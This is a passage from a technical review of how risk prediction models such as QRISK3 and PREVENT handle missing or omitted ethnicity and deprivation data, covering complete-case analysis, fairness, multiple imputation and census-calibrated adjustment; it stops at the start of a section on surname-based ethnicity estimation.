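The QRISK3 study, which used English GP records from 1998 to 2015 linked to hospital and death records, excluded patients with no Townsend deprivation score but kept those missing other predictors. This removed 31,433 (0.4%) of the 8.6 million patients aged 25 to 84 in the practices used to build the model, and 13,862 (0.5%) in the separate practices used to test it. The study used multiple imputation for missing blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index and smoking values, and put patients with no recorded ethnicity in the same category as White patients.

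Excluding so few people can hardly have changed the score for everyone else. Even if their risk was three times the average, including them would have raised the average by less than 1%.

The concern is for the excluded patients, who are mostly people in newly built houses and people without a permanent home. The QRISK3 study therefore had no data on some of the poorest people in England, although deprivation is a strong predictor in the model. A five-point rise in the Townsend score is associated with a 47% higher rate of cardiovascular disease in women of average age and an 18% higher rate in men. The developers also left the excluded patients out of the test data, so the study's accuracy figures do not apply to them.

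*When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, a guide for randomised trials, gives a rule of thumb that researchers may ignore missing data below about 5%, provided they are not losing particular kinds of patient from one of the groups they are comparing. QRISK3 excluded far fewer than 5% of its patients, but they were of a particular kind. The same exclusion might exceed the 5% limit in another dataset. It would remove 5.5 million people from the national GP data of Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues.

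A full complete-case analysis of the QRISK3 data would have discarded far more patients, because only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had all four of the clinical measurements that the developers imputed. The data used to build the score contained 417 cardiovascular events among Chinese patients. If their records were as complete as everyone else's, about 110 of those events would remain, and the margin of error for the group's event rate would grow from about 10% to about 19% either way.

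The developers fitted complete-case versions as a check, and the estimated effects of cholesterol and blood pressure were similar to those in the main model. This is reassuring about the coefficients, but the baseline risk could still have been wrong.

### Simulations of risk prediction

In *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models*, Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024) simulated patients modelled on 3,532 women with breast cancer and used eleven predictors to predict death. They deleted values of one, three or six predictors. The chance of deletion depended on other predictors and not on the outcome, so the condition for complete-case analysis held. They either dropped the incomplete patients or replaced each missing value with a single best prediction.

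Complete-case analysis did worse in every setting, even when one predictor was missing for 5% of patients. Its estimates of the AUC and of the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened) were further from the full-data values and varied more. With 750 patients and six predictors missing at rates from 15% to 60%, 57.7% of the simulated datasets had too few complete records to fit the model. The average error in patients' predicted risks was small with both methods. The study did not report results for separate groups of patients.

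These results seem to contradict Tsvetanova and colleagues, who found that complete-case analysis did better than imputation when recording depended only on the predictors. A likely reason is that Mi and colleagues never let a value affect its own chance of being missing, so imputation was also valid and could use more patients. Dropping patients has the advantage when a value does affect its own chance of being missing, as in the alcohol survey.

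Dropping patients can also give a wrong AUC even when the coefficients are correct. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, warns that complete-case analysis gives invalid performance measures unless the data are missing completely at random. This condition is much stricter than the one for correct risks, because the AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Age is a strong predictor of heart disease, so a model ranks patients better in a group aged 25 to 84 than in one aged 60 to 70, even if every predicted risk is right. If patients with complete records are older or sicker than the rest, an AUC calculated only from them may differ from the model's AUC in the clinic.

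### Does deletion make models fairer?

Some machine-learning research appears to favour deletion on grounds of fairness. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, used three standard datasets, none of them medical: 1,000 German credit applicants, 45,222 American adults classified by income, and 7,214 Florida defendants classified by whether police arrested them again within two years. The sensitive attributes (sex, race and age) were fully recorded, and the models did not use them as predictors.

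The researchers created 50% missingness in other variables, such as credit history or capital gains, under each of the three missingness mechanisms. They then deleted the incomplete rows or filled the gaps in one of three ways: with the most common value (mode imputation), with a regression prediction, or with values from the most similar people (nearest-neighbour imputation). They trained four kinds of classifier on the results: logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Finally, they tested the classifiers on complete data and measured three differences between the privileged and unprivileged groups:

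- **Demographic parity:** the difference in the share of people who get the favourable prediction.
- **Equality of opportunity:** the same difference among people whose actual outcome was favourable.
- **Predictive equality:** the same difference among people whose actual outcome was unfavourable.

A difference of zero counts as perfectly fair. The method of handling missing data had a statistically significant effect on fairness in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and fairness measure. In those 13, deletion most often gave the fairest results, and mode or nearest-neighbour imputation most often gave the least fair. Random forests were usually the fairest classifier and logistic regression was usually the least fair. The missingness mechanism made little difference. In the German data, fairer results tended to come with lower accuracy, but there was no clear trade-off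 in the other two datasets.

Earlier studies only partly agree. Bhatti and colleagues report that Fernando and colleagues (2021) also found deletion fairer but less accurate than imputation on six benchmark datasets. However, Zhang and Long (2021) found that fairness did depend on the missingness mechanism, and Caton and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of an imputation method depended on the classifier. Rankings of these methods can easily change with the dataset, the missing variable and the choice of measure.

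Bhatti and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about clinical risk scores. They did not test multiple imputation, and their imputation models left out the outcome. They also describe no test in which the outcome directly affected missingness, which is when dropping patients with missing values distorts the baseline risk.

The larger problem is that all three measures compare yes-or-no decisions and don't assess calibration. When two groups have different true risks, correct predictions can lead doctors to treat them at different rates, which is unfair by the standard of demographic parity. In Case 1 of the worked example, the complete-case model overstated everyone's risk and led doctors to treat all patients, so it would get a perfect score on all three measures. The correctly calibrated model, which led doctors to treat only the higher-risk minority, would get the worst possible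 score.

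## What happens when ethnicity or deprivation is left out of the model?

Leaving ethnicity out of a risk score removes the missing-data problem for that predictor. The developer can use every patient's record without assuming why ethnicity is missing from some, and the doctor gets a prediction even when a patient's ethnicity is unrecorded. Checking the score's performance in each ethnic group still requires the data, because an O:E ratio can only be calculated for a group if its members are known.

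The cost is that patients with the same other predictors all get the same predicted risk, whatever their group.

### Which group bears the error

Take patients who have identical values of the other predictors and belong to one of two groups. Let q be the minority's share of these patients, r₁ the minority's true risk and r₀ the majority's. With enough data, the attribute-blind model predicts q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀, so its errors (prediction minus truth) are

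minority: −(1 − q) × (r₁ − r₀)

majority: q × (r₁ − r₀)

An attribute-blind model makes a larger error for the smaller group. In the worked example, where the minority made up 20% of patients, the model's prediction was 3.2 points too low for the minority and 0.8 points too high for the majority.

The other predictors can shrink these errors in two ways. They can indicate a patient's ethnicity, as neighbourhood did in the earlier example, so that q is close to 1 for most minority patients. They can also explain the difference in risk. If the minority had more heart attacks only because more of them had diabetes, and the model included diabetes, then r₁ and r₀ would be equal among patients with the same diabetes status, and omitting ethnicity would cause none of these errors.

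The second effect can be large. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports that 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, an odds ratio of about 2.1. With the other predictors in the model, the odds ratio for Black race was 1.12. Some of that drop may come from the method used to select predictors, which can shrink coefficients. According to the same study, removing race would lower the predicted risk of an average Black patient by about 3 percentage points, based on the race coefficient alone. The error would probably be smaller if the model were refitted without race, because the other coefficients would partly compensate.

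Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of omitting the attribute. The omission raises the Brier score by q × (1 − q) × (r₁ − r₀)², which in the worked example takes it from 0.0800 to 0.0803. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would conclude that ethnicity adds almost nothing, although the model without it underpredicts the minority's risk by more than a quarter.

### Four models of colorectal cancer recurrence

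Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared four ways of handling race in the same data. The data covered 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large American health system, who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could follow high-risk patients more closely. No patient had missing race or ethnicity, so the study measures the effect of leaving these variables out of a model, separately from any effect of missing data.

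The first model left race and ethnicity out. The second added them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let every predictor have a different effect in each group, and the fourth used a separate model for each group. The researchers tested each model on patients whose data they had not used to fit it.

The model without race was well calibrated overall, with a slope of 1.00, but the slope for Black patients was 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). Its predictions for Black patients were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race lowered their slope to 1.09.

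The two most flexible models did worse. When each predictor's effect could differ by group, the overall slope fell to 0.83, and the slope for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58. This group had only 490 patients and about 60 recurrences, too few to estimate a separate weight for each predictor.

The results differ when the models guide decisions. The researchers set a low threshold, flagging patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table compares the first two models, with net benefit given as a percentage of the highest value possible in each group.

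| Group | Recurrence within 3 years | Recurrences missed, without and with race | Patients flagged unnecessarily, without and with race | Net benefit, without and with race | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% and 7.9% | 69.1% and 64.1% | 62.7 and 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% and 7.0% | 65.0% and 74.9% | 72.5 and 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% and 9.2% | 70.0% and 75.7% | 65.2 and 66.2 | 67.5 |
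| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% and 1.6% | 64.4% and 81.9% | 65.7 and 67.5 | 62.3 |

The third column gives the share of patients with a recurrence that the model missed, and the fourth gives the share of patients without a recurrence that it flagged. Adding race raised the predicted risks for the three minority groups, so the model flagged more patients in those groups who had a recurrence, but also more who did not. The opposite happened for White patients.

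Khor and colleagues conclude that including race and ethnicity made the model fairer on several measures, and the calibration results support that conclusion. The evidence on decisions is weaker because net benefit rose in two groups and fell in the other two, including Black patients, whose calibration had improved the most. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone was better than using any of the four models. The groups are small and many confidence intervals overlap, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

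One of the fairness gains is also less of an improvement than it seems. When the model included race, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047, but no group's AUROC rose. The gap narrowed mainly because the AUROC for Black patients, the highest of the four groups, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Khor and colleagues warn against choosing a model that performs equally badly for everyone.

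Manski's argument that knowing the attribute can never make decisions worse, described earlier, applies when the true probabilities are known. A model fitted to about 75 recurrences among Black patients gives only rough estimates of those probabilities.

### Why the AUROC hardly moves

Omitting race from a model can change predicted risks a great deal while leaving the AUROC almost unchanged. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give an example from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited adults in twelve southeastern US states, mostly at community health centres. The researchers used data on 77,836 people aged 40 to 74, of whom 69.1% were Black and the rest White, to predict colorectal cancer within ten years.

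Zink and colleagues studied family history, a standard predictor of this cancer. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer, after adjustment for age. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history had almost no association with cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say that they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report one (5.9% against 8.4%), although their cancer rate was higher. The researchers think that family history is less reliably reported for Black participants. They could not check the answers against relatives' medical records, but the pattern remained when they changed how they coded family history and cancer, and when they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

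A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Here the odds ratio was 1.26, too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-adjusted model included race and let the effect of family history differ between the two groups. On data held back for testing, the AUROC was:

| Participants | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.608 | 0.611 |
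| White | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| All | 0.606 | 0.613 |

These differences are tiny, but the blind model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. The adjusted model was better calibrated for both groups. It also classed more Black participants as high-risk, with 74.4% of the half of the cohort with the highest predicted risks being Black, compared with 66.1% under the blind model.

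Everyone in a group has the same race, so a race term on its own cannot change the group's AUROC. Among Black participants, only the separate weight for family history could alter the ranking.

The same point limits what we can conclude from a reassuring result for the pooled cohort equations. American doctors have used these equations since 2013 to predict heart attacks and strokes, with separate versions for Black and White patients. Researchers refitted them with and without race, using data from 11,638 participants in REGARDS, an American cohort study, who were aged 45 to 79 and had no cardiovascular disease at the start. Removing race left the C-statistic at 0.71 for Black women and 0.68 for both Black and White men, and changed it from 0.77 to 0.76 for White women. Replacing race with social factors made no real difference either. Large changes were unlikely because the researchers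 calculated each C-statistic within one race and sex.

The calibration results from REGARDS are more informative. A test comparing observed with predicted events found no significant miscalibration in any of the four groups, whether or not the model included race. The test can miss a modest error when a group has few events, but the result suggests that blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and the other predictors accounted for most of the difference in risk between Black and White participants.

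Omitting race and ethnicity is harder to justify for advanced breast cancer. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025) reports that a model used to decide how often to screen women was best calibrated for every group when it included race and ethnicity. Without them, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. With them, it identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did. Whether omission matters therefore has to be tested for each disease, with the predictors that the score will use.

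### How many decisions change?

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if it changes the doctor's decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated how often that happens for three established American models that use race. The decisions, with their risk thresholds, were whether to offer a statin (7.5% for cardiovascular disease), preventive drugs (1.67% for breast cancer) and a scan (2% for lung cancer).

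For each person in two national datasets, the researchers used the existing models to calculate the risk if that person were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and everything else stayed the same. They averaged the four risks, weighting each by the group's share of people with similar predictors. This applies the blind formula from earlier directly. The averaged predictions were too low for Black people for cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and too high for Asian people for both cancers.

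| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the blind model over treating or screening no one, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

One unit of benefit is one person with the disease getting the treatment or scan, before subtracting its cost. No ethnic group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases.

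The gain is small because most people's risks are far from the threshold and because those whose decisions change have little at stake. The threshold t is the risk at which benefits and harms balance, so treating a person with true risk r is worth r − t. With a threshold of 7.5%, someone with a true risk of 9% who misses a statin because the blind model put them at 7% loses 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 units. On the same scale, the worked example had a gain of 40 units per 10,000, twenty times the real figure for cardiovascular disease, because it placed every minority patient just above the threshold and every majority patient just below it.

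The result changes when treatment is scarce. Coots and colleagues imagined that there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample. Treatment is still worthwhile from a risk of 7.5%, so a person with a true risk of 13% who misses out loses 0.055 units. The blind model alone would bring Black people 533 units per 10,000, and using race would add about 80.

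For all these figures, Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race give the true risks. They compared two sets of predictions and did not check either against patient outcomes. They also note that a blind model fitted from scratch, with other predictors correlated with race, might do better than their averages. Finally, they assumed that the data on race were complete and correct. If a developer had to estimate the race effect from incomplete records, the small advantage of including race could shrink further or disappear.

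### Leaving out deprivation

The same logic applies to deprivation, although it is a scale rather than a set of groups. The error grows with the difference between a patient's deprivation score and the average score of patients with the same values for the other predictors.

In QRISK3, a five-point rise in the Townsend score is associated with a 47% higher rate of cardiovascular disease in women of average age. If a woman in an averagely deprived area had a ten-year risk of 8%, an otherwise identical woman in an area five points more deprived would have a risk of about 11.5%. A score without deprivation would put both near 8%, so the second woman would fall below the 10% threshold for a statin. In practice, the other predictors would recover some of the difference. Smoking, for example, would get a larger weight because it would partly stand in for deprivation.

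Scotland's ASSIGN cardiovascular risk score includes social deprivation, but the European SCORE2 and the American pooled cohort equations do not. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* (2024) argues that leaving it out may widen existing inequalities, since poorer people have more cardiovascular disease.

Deprivation, like race, looks dispensable when studies assess only a model's discrimination. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* (Xia, An and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 26,316 participants from four American studies. Low income, low education and unemployment were all associated with more heart attacks and strokes, whether measured for the person or the area. Yet adding the area measures alone to the pooled cohort equations did not improve discrimination. This finding does not show whether the predicted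 risks are correct in the poorest areas.

### PREVENT, a score without race

The American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations in 2023 to replace the pooled cohort equations. PREVENT predicts the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure over 10 and 30 years for adults aged 30 to 79. The older equations came from studies with 2,641 Black women, 1,647 Black men and more than 20,000 White people, according to *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023). PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but not for different races, because the association considers that clinical and social predictors capture the risk well enough in all groups.

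PREVENT can also use the Social Deprivation Index, an American score that the calculator looks up from the patient's zip code. The calculator still works without the index or two other optional values, laboratory tests for long-term blood sugar and protein in the urine, but it gives no result if a required value such as blood pressure is missing.

What happens to a patient with no index depends on the other optional values. R Documentation's *estimate_risk*, the manual for a program that runs the equations, sets out the rules:

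| Optional values available | Equation used when the deprivation index is missing |
|---|---|
| Neither laboratory test | Base equation, with no deprivation term |
| One laboratory test | Base equation plus that test |
| Both laboratory tests | Full equation, with deprivation marked as missing |

In the first two rows, PREVENT does not use deprivation. In the third, the full equation has a coefficient for a missing index, so it gives the patient the typical risk of otherwise similar people in the development data whose index was also missing. This is suitable only if the index is missing for similar reasons in the development data and where the equation is used. Some valid zip codes have no index, so this table can apply even to a patient whose address is known.

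The index may add little to how well the model ranks patients. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, found that adding all three optional predictors raised the C-statistic by only 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men. The version with the index was also developed on fewer patients than the base equations, and about 80% of the people in PREVENT's data were White, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026).

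Risk scores that leave out race have mostly done well in recent tests by ethnic group. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) covers more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic. Among the 298,276 who were old enough for both scores, PREVENT, which omits race, ranked patients about as well as the older pooled cohort equations, which include it. The pooled cohort equations substantially overestimated risk in every group, while PREVENT's calibration slopes were close to 1. A score without race can therefore be better calibrated for each group than a score with it, if the score with race has other faults. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different predictors.

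*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups (2026) also reports good calibration overall, but PREVENT generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults. Averaging across groups would be expected to produce such errors, but it is unlikely to explain why PREVENT also underestimated risk for White adults, since most of the development data came from White people. Accuracy also varied within the Asian group, so adding a single "Asian" category to the model would not have fixed the problem.

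Switching to PREVENT reduces the number of people who qualify for statins, and the reduction is largest for Black patients. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that adding the deprivation index offset only part of this difference, which shows that an area's deprivation is an incomplete substitute for a patient's race. The larger reduction alone does not prove that PREVENT is wrong for Black patients, because the older equations overestimated their risk too.

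### The argument over using race

Critics of using race in medical formulas point out that race is a social category, defined differently in different places and recorded inconsistently by staff. A formula that gives Black and White patients different risks may also encourage doctors to believe that the difference is biological. Defenders reply that a risk score only needs predictors correlated with the outcome, and that race can stand in for causes that health records measure badly, including the effects of racism. This answers the statistical point but does not stop people from misreading the score, and that worry was one reason for leaving race out of PREVENT.

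Another objection is that adjustment can entrench unequal care. The standard example is estimating kidney function from a blood test. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than White patients with the same result, and critics feared that this would delay Black patients' access to transplants. A race-free formula has now largely replaced the older ones. However, Khor and colleagues cite studies in which a kidney formula without race underestimated function more in Black people than in White people.

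Adjustment is most dangerous when the recorded outcome is biased. If doctors missed more cases of a disease in one group, a model that used group membership as a predictor would underestimate that group's risk. Coots and colleagues exclude such cases from their conclusions. An accurately recorded outcome can also be the wrong one to predict. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women but have a 40% higher death rate from it, so a score that predicts who will get the disease could give them low priority for prevention despite their greater risk of dying.

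Patients may also object to having their care depend on the average for their ethnic group. Every predictor in a risk score applies a group average to an individual, but people have reason to be more suspicious of race than of cholesterol because of how medicine has used race in the past.

The main argument against omitting ethnicity or deprivation is that the resulting errors affect minorities most, as the formula at the start of this section implies. Applying the same rule to everyone can then leave high-risk patients untreated. Khor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two ideas of fairness: giving the same care to patients with the same clinical characteristics, and giving more care to disadvantaged groups to bring their health up to the level of others.

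Supporters of omission have two good replies. First, Coots and colleagues found that omission changes few decisions. Second, developers can sometimes replace race with a better measurement. Khor and colleagues point to formulas for kidney function and for urinary infections in children in which other measurements replaced race without loss of accuracy in any group. Replacement works only where someone has found such a measurement and doctors routinely record it. Critics of PREVENT's deprivation index say it fails this test because it describes an area and not the patient.

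Including race does not guarantee equal accuracy either. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 American records of outpatient opioid addiction treatment to predict who would drop out early and who would stay for more than 180 days. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, with race, ethnicity, age and sex among the predictors. The models still overestimated the chance that Black patients would drop out. Corrections such as reweighting the data or using a different threshold for each group reduced some gaps, but often increased errors in other groups or lowered overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues judged fairness mainly by error rates, which can differ between groups even when every predicted risk is correct.

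### The GUIDE statement and American law

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to settle the argument. Fourteen experts in medicine, statistics, ethics, law and other fields discussed and voted on proposals over five rounds. They approved 31 statements, each supported by at least 75% of the panel.

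In GUIDE, Ladin and colleagues say that whether to include race in a model depends on how the score is used. When a doctor and patient are choosing a treatment, overestimates and underestimates can both harm the patient, so the patient wants the most accurate prediction. The panel found that including race may be justified here if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and not explained by other information doctors can obtain. When a score rations scarce resources such as donor organs, each patient benefits from a higher priority, and accuracy alone cannot make the result fair. For these uses, GUIDE calls for a separate judgement about distribution, with public input and a way to appeal.

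The panel still started from a general objection to using race in risk scores, because doing so encourages doctors to think in racial terms. It would allow race only where leaving it out would harm people of colour. It also said that developers should explain why they included race, and that doctors should tell patients when a score uses it. GUIDE recommends that developers and doctors define race in the same way, ideally using the patient's own description. Many of the health records described earlier would not meet that standard.

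The statement gives no figure for how much accuracy justifies including race, and the panel accepted that the answer may differ between diseases. By the statement's criteria, the case for keeping race is stronger in the advanced breast cancer model than in the cardiovascular equations tested in REGARDS, where removing it made little measurable difference.

American law discourages careless use of race in clinical algorithms but does not ban its use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Ladin and colleagues cite revisions proposed in 2022 that would make health systems liable for discriminatory "decisions made in reliance on clinical algorithms". The US health department's final rule, issued in 2024, requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin,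 sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty still applies to a score that omits race but uses age and sex, as PREVENT does.

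## How are missing ethnicity and deprivation values imputed?

To keep ethnicity in a risk score without dropping patients, a developer has to estimate it when it is missing from a patient's record. The estimate can draw on the rest of the record, census figures, or the patient's name and neighbourhood. It is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the patient is White and a 15% chance that they are Asian. The methods differ in which information they use and how they turn these probabilities into data.

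### Multiple imputation step by step

Donald Rubin introduced multiple imputation in 1978, according to *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation*. The most common version today is multiple imputation by chained equations. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* sets out the procedure for a general model, and for ethnicity it runs as follows:

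1. The developer fits an imputation model to the patients with a recorded ethnicity. It predicts ethnicity from the other predictors and the outcome.
2. The software replaces the model's coefficients with a random draw from the range of values that fit the data. The coefficients are only estimates, and without this step the results would look more certain than they are.
3. For each patient with no recorded ethnicity, the software calculates the probability of each group and picks one at random according to those probabilities.
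4. If other variables have gaps too, the software does the same for each in turn, using the latest filled-in values of the rest, and goes round the cycle several times. This is the "chain".
5. The software repeats the whole process to produce several completed datasets.
6. The developer fits the risk model to each dataset and combines the results.

With several ethnic groups, the imputation model is usually a multinomial logistic regression. It gives each group j a score sⱼ, which is an intercept plus the weighted predictors and outcome, and sets the score of one reference group to zero. The probability of group j is then

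P(A = j | X, Y) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Suppose White is the reference group and a patient's scores are −1.5 for Asian, −2.0 for Black and −2.5 for Mixed/Other. These scores give probabilities of 69.4% for White, 15.5% for Asian, 9.4% for Black and 5.7% for Mixed/Other. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and treats the patient as White if the number is below 0.694, as Asian if it is between 0.694 and 0.849, and so on. Across 30 imputed datasets, the patient would be White in about 21 and Asian in about five.

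The final coefficients are the averages across the datasets. Their uncertainty has two parts: the ordinary sampling error within each dataset (W) and the variation between datasets (B). For M datasets, Rubin's rules give

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

If five imputed datasets give log odds ratios of 0.40, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60 for one group, each with a standard error of 0.10, the combined estimate is 0.50. The within-dataset variance W is 0.0100 and the between-dataset variance B is 0.0058, so the total variance, W + (1 + 1/5)B, is 0.0170 and the standard error is 0.13. A developer who used only one of the datasets would report a standard error of 0.10, as if every patient's ethnicity were known.

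D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues explain that the imputation model needs every variable in the risk model, in the same form. If the effect of deprivation depends on age, as it does in QRISK3, a developer imputing deprivation has to allow for that in the imputation model. For scores that predict events over time, the imputation model needs two outcome variables. Ryan, Vernon and colleagues (2012), in *Use of name recognition software, census data and multiple imputation*, included whether each cancer patient had died and the cumulative hazard, a running total of the death rate up to the patient's death or last follow-up.

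### Random draws need the outcome, best guesses do not

In the worked example, random draws made without the outcome moved the groups' risks closer together. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues prove why this happens, and why the advice to include the outcome reverses when the developer fills in a single best prediction. They use a numerical predictor X and an outcome Y that rises by 2, on average, for each unit of X. X is missing for 37.5% of people, and a third variable helps predict it. In a simple regression, the slope is the covariance of X and Y (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of X (how spread out it is).

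| How the gaps in X are filled | Covariance of X and Y | Variance of X | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps (truth) | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Best prediction, without the outcome | 1.75 | 0.875 | 2.0 |
| Best prediction, with the outcome | 2.50 | 1.175 | 2.1 |
| Random draw, without the outcome | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Random draw, with the outcome | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

Best predictions vary less than real values because people with the same characteristics all get the same prediction. This shrinks the variance and the covariance with the outcome by the same factor, 0.7, so the slope doesn't change. Random draws restore the spread, but if they don't use the outcome, the added variation is unrelated to it and the slope falls. Including the outcome in the imputation corrects the covariance for both methods, but the best predictions still vary slightly too little, so their slope is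 too steep.

The first version of QRISK contained this mistake. Its developers drew missing cholesterol values at random without using the outcome, and the coefficient for the cholesterol ratio was 0.00 in both sexes, although cholesterol is a well-known cause of heart disease. When they added the outcome to the imputation model, the coefficients rose to 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men.

The proof covers numerical predictors in a linear model, so it applies only roughly to ethnicity. The average of a yes-or-no variable is a probability, so the equivalent of a best prediction is to enter the patient above as 0.694 White, 0.155 Asian and so on. Filling in the most likely group is worse, because it would make this patient White in every dataset, along with almost everyone else whose record gives only weak clues. The minority groups would then lose most of their members whose ethnicity is missing.

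### Matching the census

Standard multiple imputation assumes that ethnicity is missing at random. Pham and colleagues relax this assumption with the census adjustment mentioned earlier, which they call calibrated-δ adjustment. If developers know an ethnic group's share of the whole population and of the patients with recorded ethnicity, they can work out its share of the patients with missing ethnicity.

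In Case 2 of the worked example, the minority make up 20,000 of 100,000 people, but only 10,720 of the 68,000 with a recorded ethnicity. The other 9,280 must therefore make up 29.0% of the 32,000 people whose ethnicity is missing. Standard imputation would put only 15.0% of those patients in the minority. The adjustment adds a constant, δ, to the minority's score in the imputation model, which multiplies every patient's odds of belonging to the minority by the same factor. The software tries values of δ until the average probability among patients with missing ethnicity reaches 29.0%. Here the factor is about 2.33, so δ is about 0.85.

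| Case 2, patients with missing ethnicity | Minority share after standard imputation | After adjustment | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the event | 25.0% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Did not have the event | 14.6% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The match is not perfect because a single δ assumes that the odds ratio between ethnicity and the outcome is the same in patients with and without a recorded ethnicity. This is nearly true in Case 2. It fails if having the outcome affects recording very differently across ethnic groups, and Pham and colleagues suspect that the adjustment would then leave some bias. Correcting that bias might require each ethnic group's share of people with the outcome and of people without it, which a census does not provide.

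Pham and colleagues applied the method to the London GP records described earlier, where 23.4% of the 404,318 patients had no recorded ethnicity. They compared four approaches: dropping these patients, counting them all as White, standard imputation, and imputation adjusted to match London's ethnic mix in the 2011 census. With four ethnic groups, the adjustment needs three values of δ, which the software finds together.

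The adjusted method assigned most of the missing values to the Asian and Black groups, which standard imputation had left below their census shares. The first three approaches gave odds of diagnosed type 2 diabetes about 3.6 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients, and about 2.3 times as high for Black patients. The adjusted estimates were lower, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap those from the other approaches. Patients with missing ethnicity were less likely to have diagnosed diabetes, so assigning more of them to the Asian and Black groups lowered those groups' rates.

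Counting everyone with missing ethnicity as White, an approach also used in QRISK3, had the opposite effect. It added people with a low rate of diabetes to the White group, which slightly raised the odds ratios for the other ethnic groups.

The accuracy of the adjusted estimates depends on how well the census represents the patients. Their ethnic mix may have differed from London's, because the practices were not a random sample and the study excluded anyone registered for less than a year, probably including many recent migrants. The method also assumes that people report the same ethnicity to a GP as on a census form, but the mismatches that Ouyang and colleagues and others found cast doubt on that.

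A wrong population share makes the predictions less accurate. If the developer in Case 2 believed that the minority made up 25% of patients instead of 20%, the adjusted model would predict 8.3% for the majority and 10.4% for the minority, whose true risk is 12%. Standard imputation overestimated the minority's risk, at 14.2%. Pham and colleagues present their method as a sensitivity analysis to check how far the results depend on the missing-at-random assumption. It should be used that way unless the developer has good reason to trust the population figures. If the share comes from a survey, the software should also draw it at random to reflect its margin of error. In Pham and colleagues' simulations, a survey of 1,000 people made the estimates noticeably less precise.

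### Surnames and neighbourhoods

The other way to improve imputation is to find better clues. Names and addresses are proxies for ethnicity, and in the United States the standard way to combine them is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed. It starts with the ethnic mix of people who have the patient's surname, from a Census Bureau list, and updates it with the patient's address:

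P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

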